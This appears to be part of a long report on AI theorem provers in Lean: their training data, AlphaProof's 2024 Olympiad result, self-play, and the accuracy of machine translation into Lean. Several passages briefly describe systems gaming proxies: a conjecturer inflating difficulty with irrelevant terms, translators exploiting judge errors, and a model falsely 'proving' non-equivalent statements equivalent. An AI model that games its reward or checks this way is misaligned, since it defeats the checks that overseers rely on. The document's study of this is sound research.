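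### From 400 machine-written proofs to eight million

GPT-f learned mainly from proofs written by people. Most of its training data came from the roughly 38,000 proofs in the library of Metamath, a proof assistant whose only rule is substitution. Polu and Sutskever added 400 proofs of arithmetic and algebra exercises that a program had generated, about 1 per cent of the data. When they raised this share to 5 per cent, the results got worse. But adding just 100 proofs of nine-digit additions to the training data raised the larger model's success rate on such sums from 12 to 76 per cent.

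Xin and colleagues, at the Chinese company DeepSeek, reversed the proportions four years later. They collected 869,659 problems from websites with school and undergraduate exercises, exams and competitions. A model translated these into Lean, and 712,073 statements remained after filtering. At least a fifth of them were still false, so the model searched for proofs of each statement and its negation at the same time, stopping when it found either. Proofs of negations also went into the training data, so the model could learn even from a mistranslated problem. This process produced about eight million machine-written proofs, and over four rounds of retraining the success rate on miniF2F's test problems rose from 34.0 to 46.3 per cent.

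The DeepSeek team also compared human-written and machine-written training data directly. Their starting model proved 27.5 per cent of the test problems with 128 attempts at each. Training on Mathlib raised this to 31.2 per cent, and training on the machine-translated problems and their machine-written proofs raised it to 42.6 per cent. The comparison is not quite fair to Mathlib, because the machine-written set was 13 times as large. It was also more like the test, since both consist largely of competition problems, while Mathlib contains general theorems and very few exercises. In a separate experiment, training on 10,000 of the machine-written proofs gave a score of 32.0 per cent, about the same as training on all of Mathlib. This suggests that the subject of the proofs mattered at least as much as their number or who wrote them.

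Developers of later provers followed the same approach with stronger starting models. Moonshot AI's Kimina-Prover builds on a general model with 72 billion parameters, and DeepSeek-Prover-V2 starts its training by breaking theorems into smaller goals, according to *Bourbaki* (2025). Goedel-Prover-V2, from a Princeton-led team, is trained on synthetic problems of increasing difficulty. Kripner and Straka report that Goedel-Prover-V2 proves 88.1 per cent of the miniF2F test problems with 32 attempts at each, and that ByteDance's Seed-Prover reaches 99.6 per cent, so the benchmark can no longer distinguish between the best systems. Harmonic's Aristotle combines a search for Lean proofs with a model that reasons in ordinary mathematical language and translates the resulting lemmas into Lean.

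Kripner and Straka released all the data that went into NanoProof, so it is unusually easy to see what people contributed. They started with an untrained network and trained it on 10 billion tokens of mathematical text and code, then on 258,000 proof steps from Mathlib. Next, they ran the loop on 96,967 machine-translated problems. The resulting model proved 50.8 per cent of the miniF2F test problems with 16 attempts at each. Kripner and Straka think the early training is necessary because writing valid and varied tactics is hard in itself, but they didn't try leaving out the human proofs. They did try adding 64 million tokens of Lean code from GitHub, most of which people presumably wrote, but left it out because it didn't improve the results.

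| System | Text and code read first | Human formal proofs | Machine-written proofs | Statements for practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-f, Polu and Sutskever, 2020 | 276 billion tokens | about 38,000, from Metamath | 400, plus its own proofs of training theorems | the training theorems |
| Polu and colleagues, 2022 | 372 billion tokens | from about 25,000 Mathlib theorems | over 90 per cent of the data by round nine | the same theorems, 5,600 inequalities, 327 textbook problems |
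| DeepSeek-Prover, Xin and colleagues, 2024 | 120 billion tokens | Mathlib statements only, for learning to translate | about 8 million | 712,073 translated problems |
| NanoProof, Kripner and Straka, 2026 | 10 billion tokens | 258,000 proof steps from Mathlib | its own accepted proofs | 96,967 translated problems |

The column on human proofs leaves out any Lean code in a model's general training data. For a model the size of DeepSeek's, that code could include a good part of Mathlib.

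### Provers that pose their own problems

Even a loop with hundreds of thousands of statements eventually runs out of ones it can learn from. Wu, Huang and colleagues (2024) used more than 20,000 processor-days running the loop on Lean-workbook, a large collection of machine-translated problems. Dong and Ma (2025) observe in *STP* that such training soon levels off because correct proofs become too rare. They therefore have the model both propose new statements, as the conjecturer, and try to prove them, as the prover. The conjecturer trains on its past statements that the prover could only just prove, so its new ones tend to get harder as the prover improves.

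With this method, Dong and Ma's system proved 28.5 per cent of the Lean-workbook statements, compared with a previous best of 13.1 per cent for the ordinary loop. The result shows that a system can produce many of its own practice problems. But in *STP* (2025), the conjecturer starts from an existing theorem and its proof to propose a related statement, and the prover also practices on an existing set of problems.

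*LeanConjecturer* (2025) lists two weaknesses of Dong and Ma's self-play system. The conjectures tend to narrow to a few topics even when the starting theorems are varied, and training can become unstable because the data keeps changing. The conjecturer can also meet its training objective by making statements complicated instead of interesting. For example, adding five irrelevant terms to an easy identity makes it harder to prove but adds no new mathematics.

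Chen and Li (2026), in *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms*, study when this kind of growth can continue. They model all theorems as a network, with links between theorems of similar meaning. The conjecturer takes a random walk along the links, starting from theorems the system has already proved. They show that the number of proved theorems can grow exponentially if the network is well connected, meaning roughly that no large region is joined to the rest by only a few links. They also propose a measure of diversity for the conjecturer to increase, to counter the drift toward artificially complex statements.

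It's unclear whether real mathematics is well connected in this sense. A lemma about odd numbers is a short step from one about even numbers, but Cartan's filters, which let Mathlib replace 125 lemmas with one, are much further from the limits in a calculus textbook. A conjecturer that makes small variations on known theorems might take a very long time to reach such a concept, or never reach it.

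Self-play can also improve a prover that is already strong. *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (2026) reports that a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-Prover-V2, after generating 6.3 million outputs in self-play, outperformed the 671-billion-parameter version when both had four attempts per problem. But the smaller model was a trained prover before self-play began, so it had already learned from people.

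### Has the need for human input gone, or moved?

Polu and colleagues thought that continuous improvement might come down to producing suitable sets of formal statements, which take far less work to write than proofs. Later results have mostly supported them. The DeepSeek team got better results from machine-written proofs than from Mathlib's, and Kripner and Straka gained nothing from extra Lean code. *FormalML* (2025) describes one more round of the loop for DeepSeek-Prover-V2 and a version of Goedel-Prover-V2, on 88,174 problems extracted from Mathlib and four other Lean projects. The projects supplied only the statements. The models trained on proofs they had written themselves, and their single-attempt success rate rose by roughly 20 per cent.

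Researchers have trained a model without any human proofs or text, but only in small domains. They gave the model, which started with random weights, the axioms of propositional logic, arithmetic or group theory, and had it pose conjectures and try to prove them. It improved at both, so a checker and a set of axioms can be enough for a system to start learning. The result is weaker evidence about research mathematics, where a proof may depend on thousands of earlier definitions and theorems that a system would have to invent or rediscover.

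One objection is that these systems still depend on human input, but now in the form of ordinary text and problems. The best evidence for this is an old experiment in which Polu and Sutskever trained the same 700-million-parameter model on the same Metamath proofs, varying only the pretraining. Without pretraining, the model proved 31.6 per cent of the validation theorems. With pretraining on general web pages it proved 39.6 per cent, and with mathematics papers, code and a question-and-answer site added to the mix, 42.6 per cent. Pretraining also increased the gain from model size. Moving from 160 million to 700 million parameters added 2.6 percentage points without pretraining and 7.8 points with the mathematical mix.

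Formal proofs also leave out much of the thinking behind them. *Lean-STaR* describes a model that writes a short informal thought before each tactic, which improved its theorem proving. To create the training examples, a model added a plausible thought to each step of existing proofs. The thoughts are in ordinary language, which the model had learned from people's writing. Aristotle's informal reasoning also relies on the ability to use ordinary language.

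People wrote nearly all of the 869,659 problems that the DeepSeek team collected, and the problems varied widely in difficulty because they were meant for students at different stages. The team concentrated on school and undergraduate competition problems partly because more advanced topics need intricate definitions and are harder to put into Lean. Nobody has a comparable collection of hundreds of thousands of graded research problems. Systems that need practice beyond the undergraduate level would have to get problems from papers, formal libraries or their own conjectures.

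The library is easy to overlook because counts of training data don't include it. When a model proves a theorem in one line by citing a lemma from Mathlib, it relies on the human proof of that lemma. Every success rate in this section for a Lean prover depends on such proofs.

The evidence suggests that developers no longer need people to write more formal proofs to improve provers, but it doesn't show that they could have reached this point without the formal proofs people had already written. All of the large systems began with human text, and most were also trained on human-written Lean code at some point. The proofs a model writes in later rounds depend on what it learned in the first, so the proportion of machine-written data is a poor measure of independence from human work.

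### What general-purpose models change

In early 2024, GPT-4 proved 23.0 per cent of the miniF2F test problems with 64 attempts at each. The specialized DeepSeek-Prover proved twice as many. General models have since become very good at Lean. *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026) lists several provers that are essentially ordinary models with tools attached. One of them, Numina-Lean-Agent, is Claude Code with extra access to Lean. According to Xena, about 45 per cent of the 722 mathematics papers that OpenAI released in October 2026 came with some Lean code. Taylor offers instructions for checking a paper that any mathematician with a subscription to a leading model can follow. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis he had found with Claude. The proof is roughly 17 million lines of Lean, according to Hindustan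 Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*.

Companies still release specialized models, such as Mistral AI's *Leanstral 1.5* from June 2026, a 119-billion-parameter model for writing Lean proofs and translating mathematics into Lean. But a developer who wants a capable prover can now start with a general model and give it access to the checker, without first collecting a training set of formal proofs. This makes it more plausible that broad mathematical and programming ability carries over to Lean, and that the shortage of formal proofs was a less serious obstacle than it seemed in 2024.

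The success of general models doesn't show that human proofs were unnecessary. These models have probably been trained on more human proofs than any earlier specialized prover, since Mathlib and most other Lean projects are public. Anthropic and OpenAI don't publish their training data, so outsiders can't tell how much Lean code their models were trained on or how much they trained with a checker. Kripner and Straka note that even for open provers built on general models, nobody outside can inspect the original training text to see whether it contained the test problems. Their success is therefore good evidence about what developers need to collect today, but weak evidence about what the models learned from.

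### Experiments that could decide it

The most direct test would be to train two large models in the same way, except that one gets no formal proofs. Its training text could still include textbooks, papers, Lean's manual, and the definitions and statements in Mathlib. Both models would then go through the same loop with the same amount of computing. If the model without proofs caught up, that would show that human proofs only speed up the early rounds. If it stayed behind, or never wrote enough valid tactics to get the loop going, human proofs would be necessary. The hard part would be removing every formal proof from the training text, including proofs by earlier models that had learned from people.

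A matching experiment would keep the formal proofs and remove ordinary mathematics. GPT-f's comparison is a small version of this, but it stopped after the first stage of training, before the loop could make up for what the model hadn't read. To test whether systems need human problems, researchers could run the loop on one system's own conjectures alone and compare that system with one that trains on problems written by people. The final test should use theorems from recent research, in areas where the library already has the definitions, because many systems have now trained on problems like those in miniF2F.

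Human proofs probably matter most at the start. The 100 examples of nine-digit addition and the 100 easy inequalities suggest that a model needs some demonstrations but can go well beyond them. Ordinary mathematical writing looks harder to replace. Training on it gave GPT-f a large advantage even when the formal proofs were the same, and no self-play system has yet shown that it can work without it outside a small domain.

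## What human input lay behind AlphaProof's result at the 2024 Mathematical Olympiad?

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is a yearly contest for school students, who get two sessions of four and a half hours to solve six problems worth seven points each. In July 2024 two Google DeepMind systems scored 28 of the 42 points, one short of a gold medal, according to the company's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024). AlphaProof wrote three of the four solutions in Lean, and AlphaGeometry 2, which has its own formal language for geometry, found the other. Hubert, Mehta and colleagues published the full description of AlphaProof in November 2025, in *Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning*.

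AlphaProof generated most of its own training proofs, but people contributed at every stage, from the text it first trained on to the Lean statements of the contest problems.

### A proof as a game for one player

AlphaProof treats proving a theorem in Lean as a game. A position consists of the available assumptions and the goals still to be proved, as a person would see them in Lean's editor. A move is a tactic, and the player wins when no goals remain. The design comes from AlphaZero, the DeepMind system that learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself.

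AlphaProof's neural network takes the current state of a proof as input, proposes tactics and estimates how hard the remaining goal is. A tree search then explores what follows from each proposed tactic. The network has 3 billion parameters, according to the supplement to the paper by Hubert and colleagues, far fewer than the 671-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-Prover-V2.

Suppose the goal is to prove that n(n + 1) is even for every natural number n. The network might propose induction, separate cases for even and odd n, or an arithmetic tactic that fails at once. Induction leaves two goals, proving that 0 × 1 is even and that (k + 1)(k + 2) is even whenever k(k + 1) is. The search mostly explores the branches with the best estimates but sometimes returns to neglected ones. A chess program can list every legal move, but there are infinitely many possible tactics, so AlphaProof samples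 six at a time and draws more for positions the search keeps returning to.

Another difference from chess is that a tactic can split one goal into several, all of which must be proved. *AlphaProof Paper* (2025), a reader's notes on a co-author's blog post, explains that AlphaProof rates such a position by its hardest goal. Otherwise a tactic that leaves nine trivial goals and one impossible goal would look like progress.

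### From human text to its own proofs

DeepMind first trained the network on 300 billion tokens of text, then fine-tuned it on 300,000 examples from Mathlib, each pairing a position in a proof with the tactic a person had used there. NanoProof, a small prover from Prague, learned from about the same number of examples.

The main stage was reinforcement learning, which needed statements to prove. DeepMind collected about a million problems in ordinary language and fine-tuned its general model Gemini to translate them into Lean. This produced about 80 million formal statements, according to Nature Asia (2025). Many of these translations were wrong, but AlphaProof, like DeepSeek-Prover, could learn from disproving a statement as well as from proving one. In this stage, it spent half of its attempts trying to disprove statements.

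A program called the matchmaker chose which statements AlphaProof worked on. It gave a weight of 1 to statements it classed as interesting, 0.1 to undecided ones and 0.001 to those AlphaProof could already prove reliably, and it dropped statements that AlphaProof had disproved. The first attempt at a statement was limited to 250 steps of tree search. Each failure raised the limit by 17 per cent, up to a maximum of 16,000 steps, reached after 27 failures.

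AlphaProof never stopped training on human proofs. During the main stage a tenth of the training examples still came from Mathlib. The stage had a million training steps with 4,096 examples each, so about 410 million of the examples were human ones:

1,000,000 × 4,096 × 0.1 ≈ 410 million

410 million ÷ 300,000 ≈ 1,400

AlphaProof trained on each human example about 1,400 times. The supplement doesn't report results without these examples, so they may have been essential or only a precaution.

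### Training on the problem itself

If its search failed on a hard problem, AlphaProof trained further on variants of that problem, which could number in the millions. Hubert and colleagues call this test-time reinforcement learning. It gets around the problem of sparse rewards because some variants are easy enough to prove at once and others are a little harder.

The last problem of 2024 shows what useful variants might look like. It calls a function f on the rational numbers "aquaesulian" if, for every x and y, at least one of these equations holds:

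f(x + f(y)) = f(x) + y

f(f(x) + y) = x + f(y)

Contestants had to find the largest number of different values that f(r) + f(−r) can take for a single function f. One variant of the problem could be to prove that f(0) = 0, which is true and helps with the full solution. Another could be to prove that f(r) + f(−r) is always 0, which is true for f(x) = x but false for f(x) = 2⌊x⌋ − x, where ⌊x⌋ means x rounded down to a whole number. For that function the sum is 0 if r is whole and −2 if it isn't. The answer to the original problem is 2, and disproving the second variant gives half of the proof by showing that two values are possible.

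The supplement gives the percentage of past Olympiad problems that AlphaProof solved in each subject. A TPU is one of Google's machine-learning chips.

| Computing per problem | Algebra | Number theory | Combinatorics |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 TPU-minutes, search only | 44.8 | 38.6 | 11.2 |
| 12 TPU-hours, search only | 53.1 | 61.3 | 13.5 |
| 50 TPU-days, with test-time training | 67.9 | 70.3 | 17.6 |
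| 500 TPU-days, with test-time training | 72.6 | 75.7 | 20.3 |

In algebra, 360 times as much searching added about 8 percentage points to the success rate. Test-time training, with a further hundredfold increase in computing, added another 15. This suggests that test-time training helps, but the supplement gives no figure for 50 TPU-days of search alone, so some of the gain may come from the extra computing. On geometry problems from the Putnam, an American contest for undergraduates, the success rate fell from 39.5 to 30.0 per cent when AlphaProof went from 12 TPU-hours of search to 50 TPU-days with test-time training. At the highest setting, a single chip would need 16 months for one problem.

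### The six problems of 2024

| Problem | Subject | Task | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Algebra | Find every real α for which ⌊α⌋ + ⌊2α⌋ + … + ⌊nα⌋ is a multiple of n, for all n | AlphaProof: the even integers |
| 2 | Number theory | Find all pairs (a, b) for which the greatest common divisor of aⁿ + b and bⁿ + a stops changing as n grows | AlphaProof: only (1, 1) |
| 3 | Combinatorics | Show that part of a sequence that counts its own entries eventually repeats | Unsolved |
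| 4 | Geometry | Show that two angles in a figure add up to 180° | AlphaGeometry 2 |
| 5 | Combinatorics | Find how many attempts a snail needs to cross a board with hidden monsters | Unsolved |
| 6 | Algebra | The aquaesulian functions | AlphaProof: 2 |

Only five of the 609 contestants solved problem 6, the hardest of the contest. Timothy Gowers, a Fields medalist who marked AlphaProof's solutions, said that finding such a non-obvious construction was well beyond what he had thought a program could do.

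AlphaGeometry 2 solved problem 4 within 19 seconds of receiving the formal version, by adding a point that created several pairs of similar triangles. Its language model had trained on synthetic geometry problems, so this solution probably relied least on human proofs.

The other solutions took up to three days. Scientific American reports a total of more than 60 hours, compared with the nine that contestants get. In *IMO results from Google DeepMind* (2024), a chat thread started by Eric Wieser of the AlphaProof team, Buzzard asked whether the company could claim a silver medal, since the students would have solved far more problems in three days. The extra time makes the medal comparison loose, but it matters less to the question of human input, because nobody helped AlphaProof with the mathematics during those days.

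### What people did at the contest

People translated all six problems into formal language by hand, even though DeepMind had a translator that had already produced 80 million statements. A bad translation in training wastes some computing, but in the contest it would have made the solution useless. Joseph Myers, an experienced Lean user who chaired the committee that selected the problems, wrote his own formal statement of the snail problem and warned that mistakes are easy to make when translating problems of that kind.

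Four of the problems asked for an answer as well as a proof. Wieser confirmed that AlphaProof received a statement with a gap where the answer belonged. His team also had to restrict what could go into the gap, because Lean alone cannot check what counts as an answer. For problem 1, someone could fill the gap with "the set of all α that have this property", which would make the theorem true and trivial to prove. Mathematicians accept "the even integers" as an answer because it tells them something they didn't know.

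The candidate answers came from Gemini 1.5 Pro, which could run Python programs and had hand-written examples in its prompt. It generated hundreds of candidates, including the right one for every problem that needed an answer, according to a passage from the paper quoted in Wieser's thread *AlphaProof Paper (discussion)* (2025). One of these was the snail problem, which AlphaProof then failed to prove. Most wrong answers are easy to eliminate. If the candidate for problem 1 is "all integers", then α = 1 and n = 2 give 1 + 2 = 3, which isn't a multiple of 2. If the candidate is "only 0", then α = 2 refutes it, because 2 + 4 + … + 2n = n(n + 1), which is always a multiple of n.

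Mathlib contributed to the proofs directly. AlphaProof's solution to an inequality from the 2020 Olympiad, which the supplement prints, shows how much a single line can take from it. The problem gives four positive numbers a ≥ b ≥ c ≥ d that add up to 1 and asks for a proof that

(a + 2b + 3c + 4d) · aᵃbᵇcᶜdᵈ < 1.

The proof has two steps. It first cites a theorem from Mathlib, the weighted inequality between geometric and arithmetic means, which gives

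aᵃbᵇcᶜdᵈ ≤ a² + b² + c² + d².

The remaining step is an inequality between polynomials. AlphaProof passes it to `nlinarith`, a tactic that people wrote to prove such inequalities automatically, along with a few hints about which expressions to combine. AlphaProof chose the theorem and the hints, which is the hard part for a contestant, but it didn't have to prove the theorem or work out the algebra.

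The library may also help explain the two failures, both on combinatorics problems. Myers later formalized solutions to both. His solution to problem 5, finished in November 2024, was longer than any Olympiad solution then in Mathlib's archive or in Compfiles, a separate collection of competition problems. His solution to problem 3, finished weeks later, was longer still. Combinatorics problems often describe a game or process in everyday terms, and a Lean author has to define the objects before proving anything about them. The low success rates for combinatorics in the supplement fit this explanation, but they don't rule out that AlphaProof was simply worse at finding the ideas.

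Gowers and Myers marked the solutions by the contest's rules and gave full marks to all four. Lean had already checked the three from AlphaProof, so marking them mainly confirmed that the formal statements and the answers matched the problems. Lean experts added comments to the published proofs, which are very hard to read without them. Nine Lean experts advised on the project, including Nash, who had worked with Massot on sphere eversion. Google DeepMind also thanked the contributors to Lean and Mathlib and said AlphaProof would not have been possible without them.

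### Did AlphaProof learn beyond human data?

AlphaProof started with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people and then generated a hundred million more by interacting with Lean, according to *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025) by David Silver, who advised the AlphaProof team, and Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning. They say this let it find solutions outside the range of existing proofs. AlphaProof is one of their main examples in arguing that AI systems will increasingly learn from their own experience because human data is running out in fields such as mathematics.

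Their figure for human proofs fits the 300,000 examples in the supplement if proofs average about three tactics. AlphaProof's proofs also support their reading. Van Doorn noticed that the solution to problem 2 begins with an induction on the number 12, written as 10 + 2, which no person would write. It then solves the whole problem in the first case and finds that the second is trivial. Morrison, looking at the strange syntax, thought AlphaProof was closer to AlphaZero playing against Lean than to Gemini reading human proofs. Van Doorn and Morrison were judging from three solutions, but a program that only imitated Mathlib would be unlikely to produce proofs like these.

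Silver and Sutton's description is incomplete because they count only proofs. AlphaZero learned Go from the rules, starting with random play, whereas AlphaProof started with 300 billion tokens of text and practiced on a million problems that DeepMind had collected, so it did not have to work out for itself which questions were worth attempting. Gemini, which had learned from human writing, translated the problems and proposed the answers, and also seems to have produced the variants for test-time training. A participant in Wieser's first thread similarly contrasted AlphaProof with a system given only Lean's code and told to prove theorems.

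AlphaProof overcame the scarcity of human formal proofs, but it relied on other human material that was plentiful. Its experience consisted mostly of exercises that people had designed to be solvable and instructive. A field without such exercises would be a better test of Silver and Sutton's claim. Hubert and colleagues present the result as learning from "grounded experience", meaning attempts that Lean checks. That description is easier to defend than a claim that AlphaProof learned without people.

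### How far the result carried

Hubert and colleagues acknowledge that AlphaProof has limitations on other kinds of difficult problem, Nature Asia reports. Outside observers disagreed in 2024 about how serious these were. Buzzard expected it to contribute little to research, because Olympiad problems need only a small, well-defined list of techniques and no calculus or group theory. *AlphaProof and the IMO*, an independent analysis, concluded that AlphaProof still could not do anything people would consider creative, but that the formal verifier might make it easier to scale up than other systems. Morrison thought it could be useful much sooner. Mathematicians often want to know whether a small statement is true before they build on it, and a machine's confirmation would help even if nobody could follow the proof.

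Buzzard illustrated his doubts with a contest he called ridiculous, which was to prove the Riemann hypothesis as stated in Mathlib. In the same thread, Will Sawin suggested a more modest test, a list of 573 open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. A member of Google DeepMind's team has since reported that a successor, AlphaProof Nexus, solved nine Erdős problems.

### Later Olympiads, with and without Lean

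In 2025 Google returned to the contest without AlphaProof. An advanced version of Gemini scored 35 of 42 points, enough for a gold medal, and Thaman's thread *gdm claims gold medal* (2025) reports that it didn't use Lean. Gemini worked from the official English wording and kept to the contestants' time limit. Asher's *OpenAI IMO Gold Medal* (2025) reports that OpenAI announced a gold-medal score for a language model that worked without Lean, internet access or other tools.

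Neither company had to translate the problems, but both needed people to read the solutions, because no kernel could check them. The contest's president confirmed Google's result. *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* quotes Google as saying that it also gave Gemini a curated collection of good solutions and some general hints on how to approach Olympiad problems.

Other companies continued with Lean. Harmonic solved five of the six problems in 2025 and ByteDance four, according to Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad—But Mathematicians Aren’t Impressed*, and in both cases the questions first had to be adapted for the models. Unlike AlphaProof, Harmonic's Aristotle can use an informal proof to guide its search.

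The higher scores of 2025 aren't directly comparable with AlphaProof's 28 points, because the two contests had different problems. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* argues that they don't even show that language models had caught up with AlphaProof. AlphaProof's most notable achievement was solving the 2024 problem on aquaesulian functions, rated 40 on a common scale of Olympiad difficulty that runs up to 60. The language models of 2025 solved five problems and failed on the hardest one, so nobody could tell from that contest whether they would have solved the aquaesulian problem.

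## How well can machines translate ordinary mathematics into Lean?

In 2024 Google DeepMind used a machine translator to write AlphaProof's practice statements but had people translate the six Olympiad problems by hand. Translators have improved greatly since then. The strongest general models of 2026 probably translate more than four out of five university textbook statements correctly. Measured rates are far lower for graduate mathematics, although those tests used smaller models.

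Researchers call this kind of translation autoformalization. They call a translation faithful if the formal statement says what the informal one means.

### Why translators are hard to train

Software that translates English into French learns from millions of sentences that exist in both languages, but formal mathematics has almost no such pairs. *Autoformalization with Large Language Models* (2022) notes that the web contained practically no English statements paired with versions in Isabelle.

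A sentence can have many correct translations. In Lean, "n is even" can become `Even n`, `2 ∣ n`, `n % 2 = 0` or `∃ k, n = 2 * k`. These have little text in common, so a program can't grade a translation by comparing its text with a reference translation. A wrong translation may also differ from a right one by a single symbol.

Lean can check whether a proof is valid, which gives a clear reward for training, but it can't check whether a translation keeps the original meaning. Developers therefore train translators against a substitute, usually another program's rating, and the translator can learn to exploit the errors that program misses. Li, Ammanamanchi and colleagues (2026) point out in *SemantEq* that a substitute can also hinder the translator by rejecting valid rewordings.

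### From prompting to reinforcement learning

The earliest method with large language models was to show a model a few statements with their translations and ask it to translate another. In 2022, OpenAI's Codex used this method to translate one problem into Isabelle perfectly, but it got another wrong. The version of Google's PaLM with 540 billion parameters succeeded on a problem that the versions with 8 billion and 64 billion failed.

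Poiroux, Weiss and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Autoformalization using Type Checking*, gave GPT-4o twelve examples and had it translate ProofNet, a set of undergraduate exercises. They checked the translations by hand and found 31.0 per cent correct. They then had it translate each exercise 50 times, discarded the versions that didn't compile, and kept the one whose wording was closest to the others. This raised the rate to 45.1 per cent. A correct version was often among the 50 but wasn't selected.

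Models are better at explaining Lean in English than at writing Lean from English, so developers use them this way to make more training examples. *ProofNet* (2023) had a model describe Mathlib's theorems in English, then trained a smaller model to translate the descriptions back into Lean. The Lean half of each pair is sound, so any mistakes are in the English half. *Multilingual Mathematical Autoformalization* (2023) describes 332,000 pairs made this way. Mathlib's size limits how many pairs this method can produce, so *ATLAS* (2025) has models write new statements about concepts taken from Mathlib. But Poiroux and colleagues found that models trained on the existing collections did no better on research statements than the same models before that training.

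Reinforcement learning can train a translator without paired English and Lean statements. In *FormaRL* (2025), a translation earns a reward if it compiles and a language model judges it equivalent to the original. *Improving Lean4 Autoformalization via Cycle Consistency Fine-tuning* (2026) translates the result back into English and rewards similarity to the original sentence, measured by turning both into lists of numbers. Dropping a word like "nonempty" may barely change this score. *CriticLean* (2025) trains the judge, and *ReForm* (2025) uses that judge to reward its translator.

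*MathForm* (2026) uses the same judging prompt to filter the training data, compute part of the reward and measure the result, so the final score won't reflect errors that the judge misses.

### A matrix theorem that reads well

Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Compilation*, had an AI agent translate a textbook statement about matrices. It says that if a nonempty set G of real n × n matrices is closed under products and inverses, then G contains the identity matrix. In slightly tidied form, the agent's translation was:

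```
theorem one_mem_of_closed {n : ℕ}
    (G : Set (Matrix (Fin n) (Fin n) ℝ))
    (hne : G.Nonempty)
    (hmul : ∀ A ∈ G, ∀ B ∈ G, A * B ∈ G)
    (hinv : ∀ A ∈ G, A⁻¹ ∈ G) :
    1 ∈ G := by
  sorry
```

On paper the proof takes one line. For any A in G, the inverse of A is also in G, and so is their product, which is the identity.

The Lean version is false. On paper, "closed under inverses" implies that every matrix in G has an inverse. Mathlib defines A⁻¹ for every square matrix A and sets it to the zero matrix when A has no true inverse, just as it sets 1/0 to 0. If G contains only the zero matrix, it meets all three conditions, because it is nonempty, 0 × 0 = 0 and 0⁻¹ = 0, but it doesn't contain the identity. Requiring every matrix in G to have a nonzero determinant fixes the statement.

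Three human reviewers gave this translation 10, 5 and 2 points out of 10. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave it 10 and GPT-5.2 gave it 6.

### What the automatic tests miss

Compiling a translation catches misspelled names and operations on the wrong kind of object. Across 65 combinations of model and method, Poiroux and colleagues compared the share of translations that compiled with the share that people judged correct. The correlation was 0.66, too weak for the compile rate to replace human judgment.

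Another test translates the Lean back into English and compares the result with the original English. Mei and Douglas (2026), in *Beyond LLM Judge*, first remove the comments from the Lean code, so that the translating model can't copy the author's intention from them, and then have a second model compare the two versions. For the matrix theorem, the back-translation would very likely say "closed under products and inverses", as the textbook does. Mei and Douglas found a worse case in a theorem about the Fresnel functions. Its hypotheses contradicted each other, so any conclusion would have followed from them. The back-translation still passed as faithful, and they found the fault only when they reviewed the proof.

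Two mechanical checks can catch some mistranslations. The first computes both sides of an identity at sample points. For example, the gamma function satisfies Γ(s)Γ(1 − s) = π/sin(πs), and both sides equal π at s = 1/2. If a translation has sin(s) in place of sin(πs), the right-hand side comes to about 6.55. This check can miss a translation that fails only at isolated points, and it doesn't apply to definitions or limits. The second check replaces a theorem's conclusion with an arbitrary placeholder and reruns the proof. If the proof still works, the hypotheses probably contradict each other.

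Most developers ask a language model whether the Lean statement matches the original. Mei and Douglas tested language models as judges on 471 statements about special functions, 289 of them wrong. GPT-5.5 accepted 178, of which 28 were wrong, and Claude Opus 4.6 accepted 232, of which 72 were wrong. Both did worse when judging 16 statements at once. Mei and Douglas's own method, which adds back-translation and the mechanical checks, accepted 105, of which 5 were wrong. But it flagged 45 per cent of the correct statements, which a person then has to check. They used the method to formalize about 1,000 entries of a standard reference work on mathematical functions, roughly a tenth of it, in two person-months.

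If someone has a trusted formal version, a program can try to prove that it and the translation imply each other. The matrix theorem would fail this test, because a false statement can't be equivalent to a true one. But all true statements that Lean can prove are equivalent in this sense. "5 is prime" implies "√2 is irrational", since Mathlib has a proof of the second that doesn't use the first. The test therefore accepts more unrelated pairs as the prover improves.

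Poiroux and colleagues limited the problem by allowing only a few fixed proof strategies. Li and colleagues instead examine the finished proof and accept it only if it turns one statement into the other by permitted steps, such as rearranging the logic, rewriting with an equation from the library or renaming variables. On 1,303 pairs from ProofNet, their program accepted 65.6 per cent of the correct translations and no wrong ones, while the older method accepted 61.8 per cent of the correct translations and ten wrong ones. These figures use labels that Li and colleagues revised, partly by rechecking pairs that their own programs had not accepted. With the original labels, their program accepted 51.4 per cent of the correct translations and the older method 48.8 per cent.

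When researchers let GPT-5.6 Sol write the equivalence proofs without restrictions, it "proved" 45 of 104 non-equivalent pairs equivalent, and their program rejected all 45. The method needs a trusted reference, and a translation that repeats a mistake in the reference will pass.

### Measured accuracy

Zhang and colleagues took 227 statements from four free textbooks on real analysis, complex analysis, topology and algebra. They accepted a translation if it compiled and both GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored it at least 9 out of 10. Their agent, GPT-5.2 with tools for drafting, searching Mathlib and reading Lean's error messages, produced 198 translations that compiled, but only 131 were accepted, or 57.7 per cent of the 227 statements. Without the tools, GPT-5.2's acceptance rate was about 20 per cent.

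The error messages made the biggest difference. With that tool alone, the number of translations that compiled rose from 54 to 203, while the number accepted rose from 45 to 127. According to the two judges, then, nearly half of the additional translations that compiled had the wrong meaning.

People checked the judges. An expert confirmed 67 of a sample of 70 accepted translations. Three reviewers went through the 67 that had compiled but been turned down, and by majority found 13 of them faithful. If the sample is representative, the agent's true rate was:

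(131 × 67/70 + 13) ÷ 227 ≈ 61 per cent

On 59 translations by Harmonic's Aristotle, pairs of reviewers agreed on 76 to 91 per cent, and the automatic rule matched the majority on 92 per cent. It would be hard to build a judge that agrees with people much more often than the rule does.

GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 did far better with one attempt and no tools. GPT-5.2, the only judge this time, accepted 83 per cent of each model's statements. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol then reviewed the 54 rejected translations that had compiled, and classified only four as real errors. One of these, by Opus 5.5, was meant to count the different groups of a certain kind with n elements, but Lean filled in the same standard multiplication for every group, so the count was always 1.

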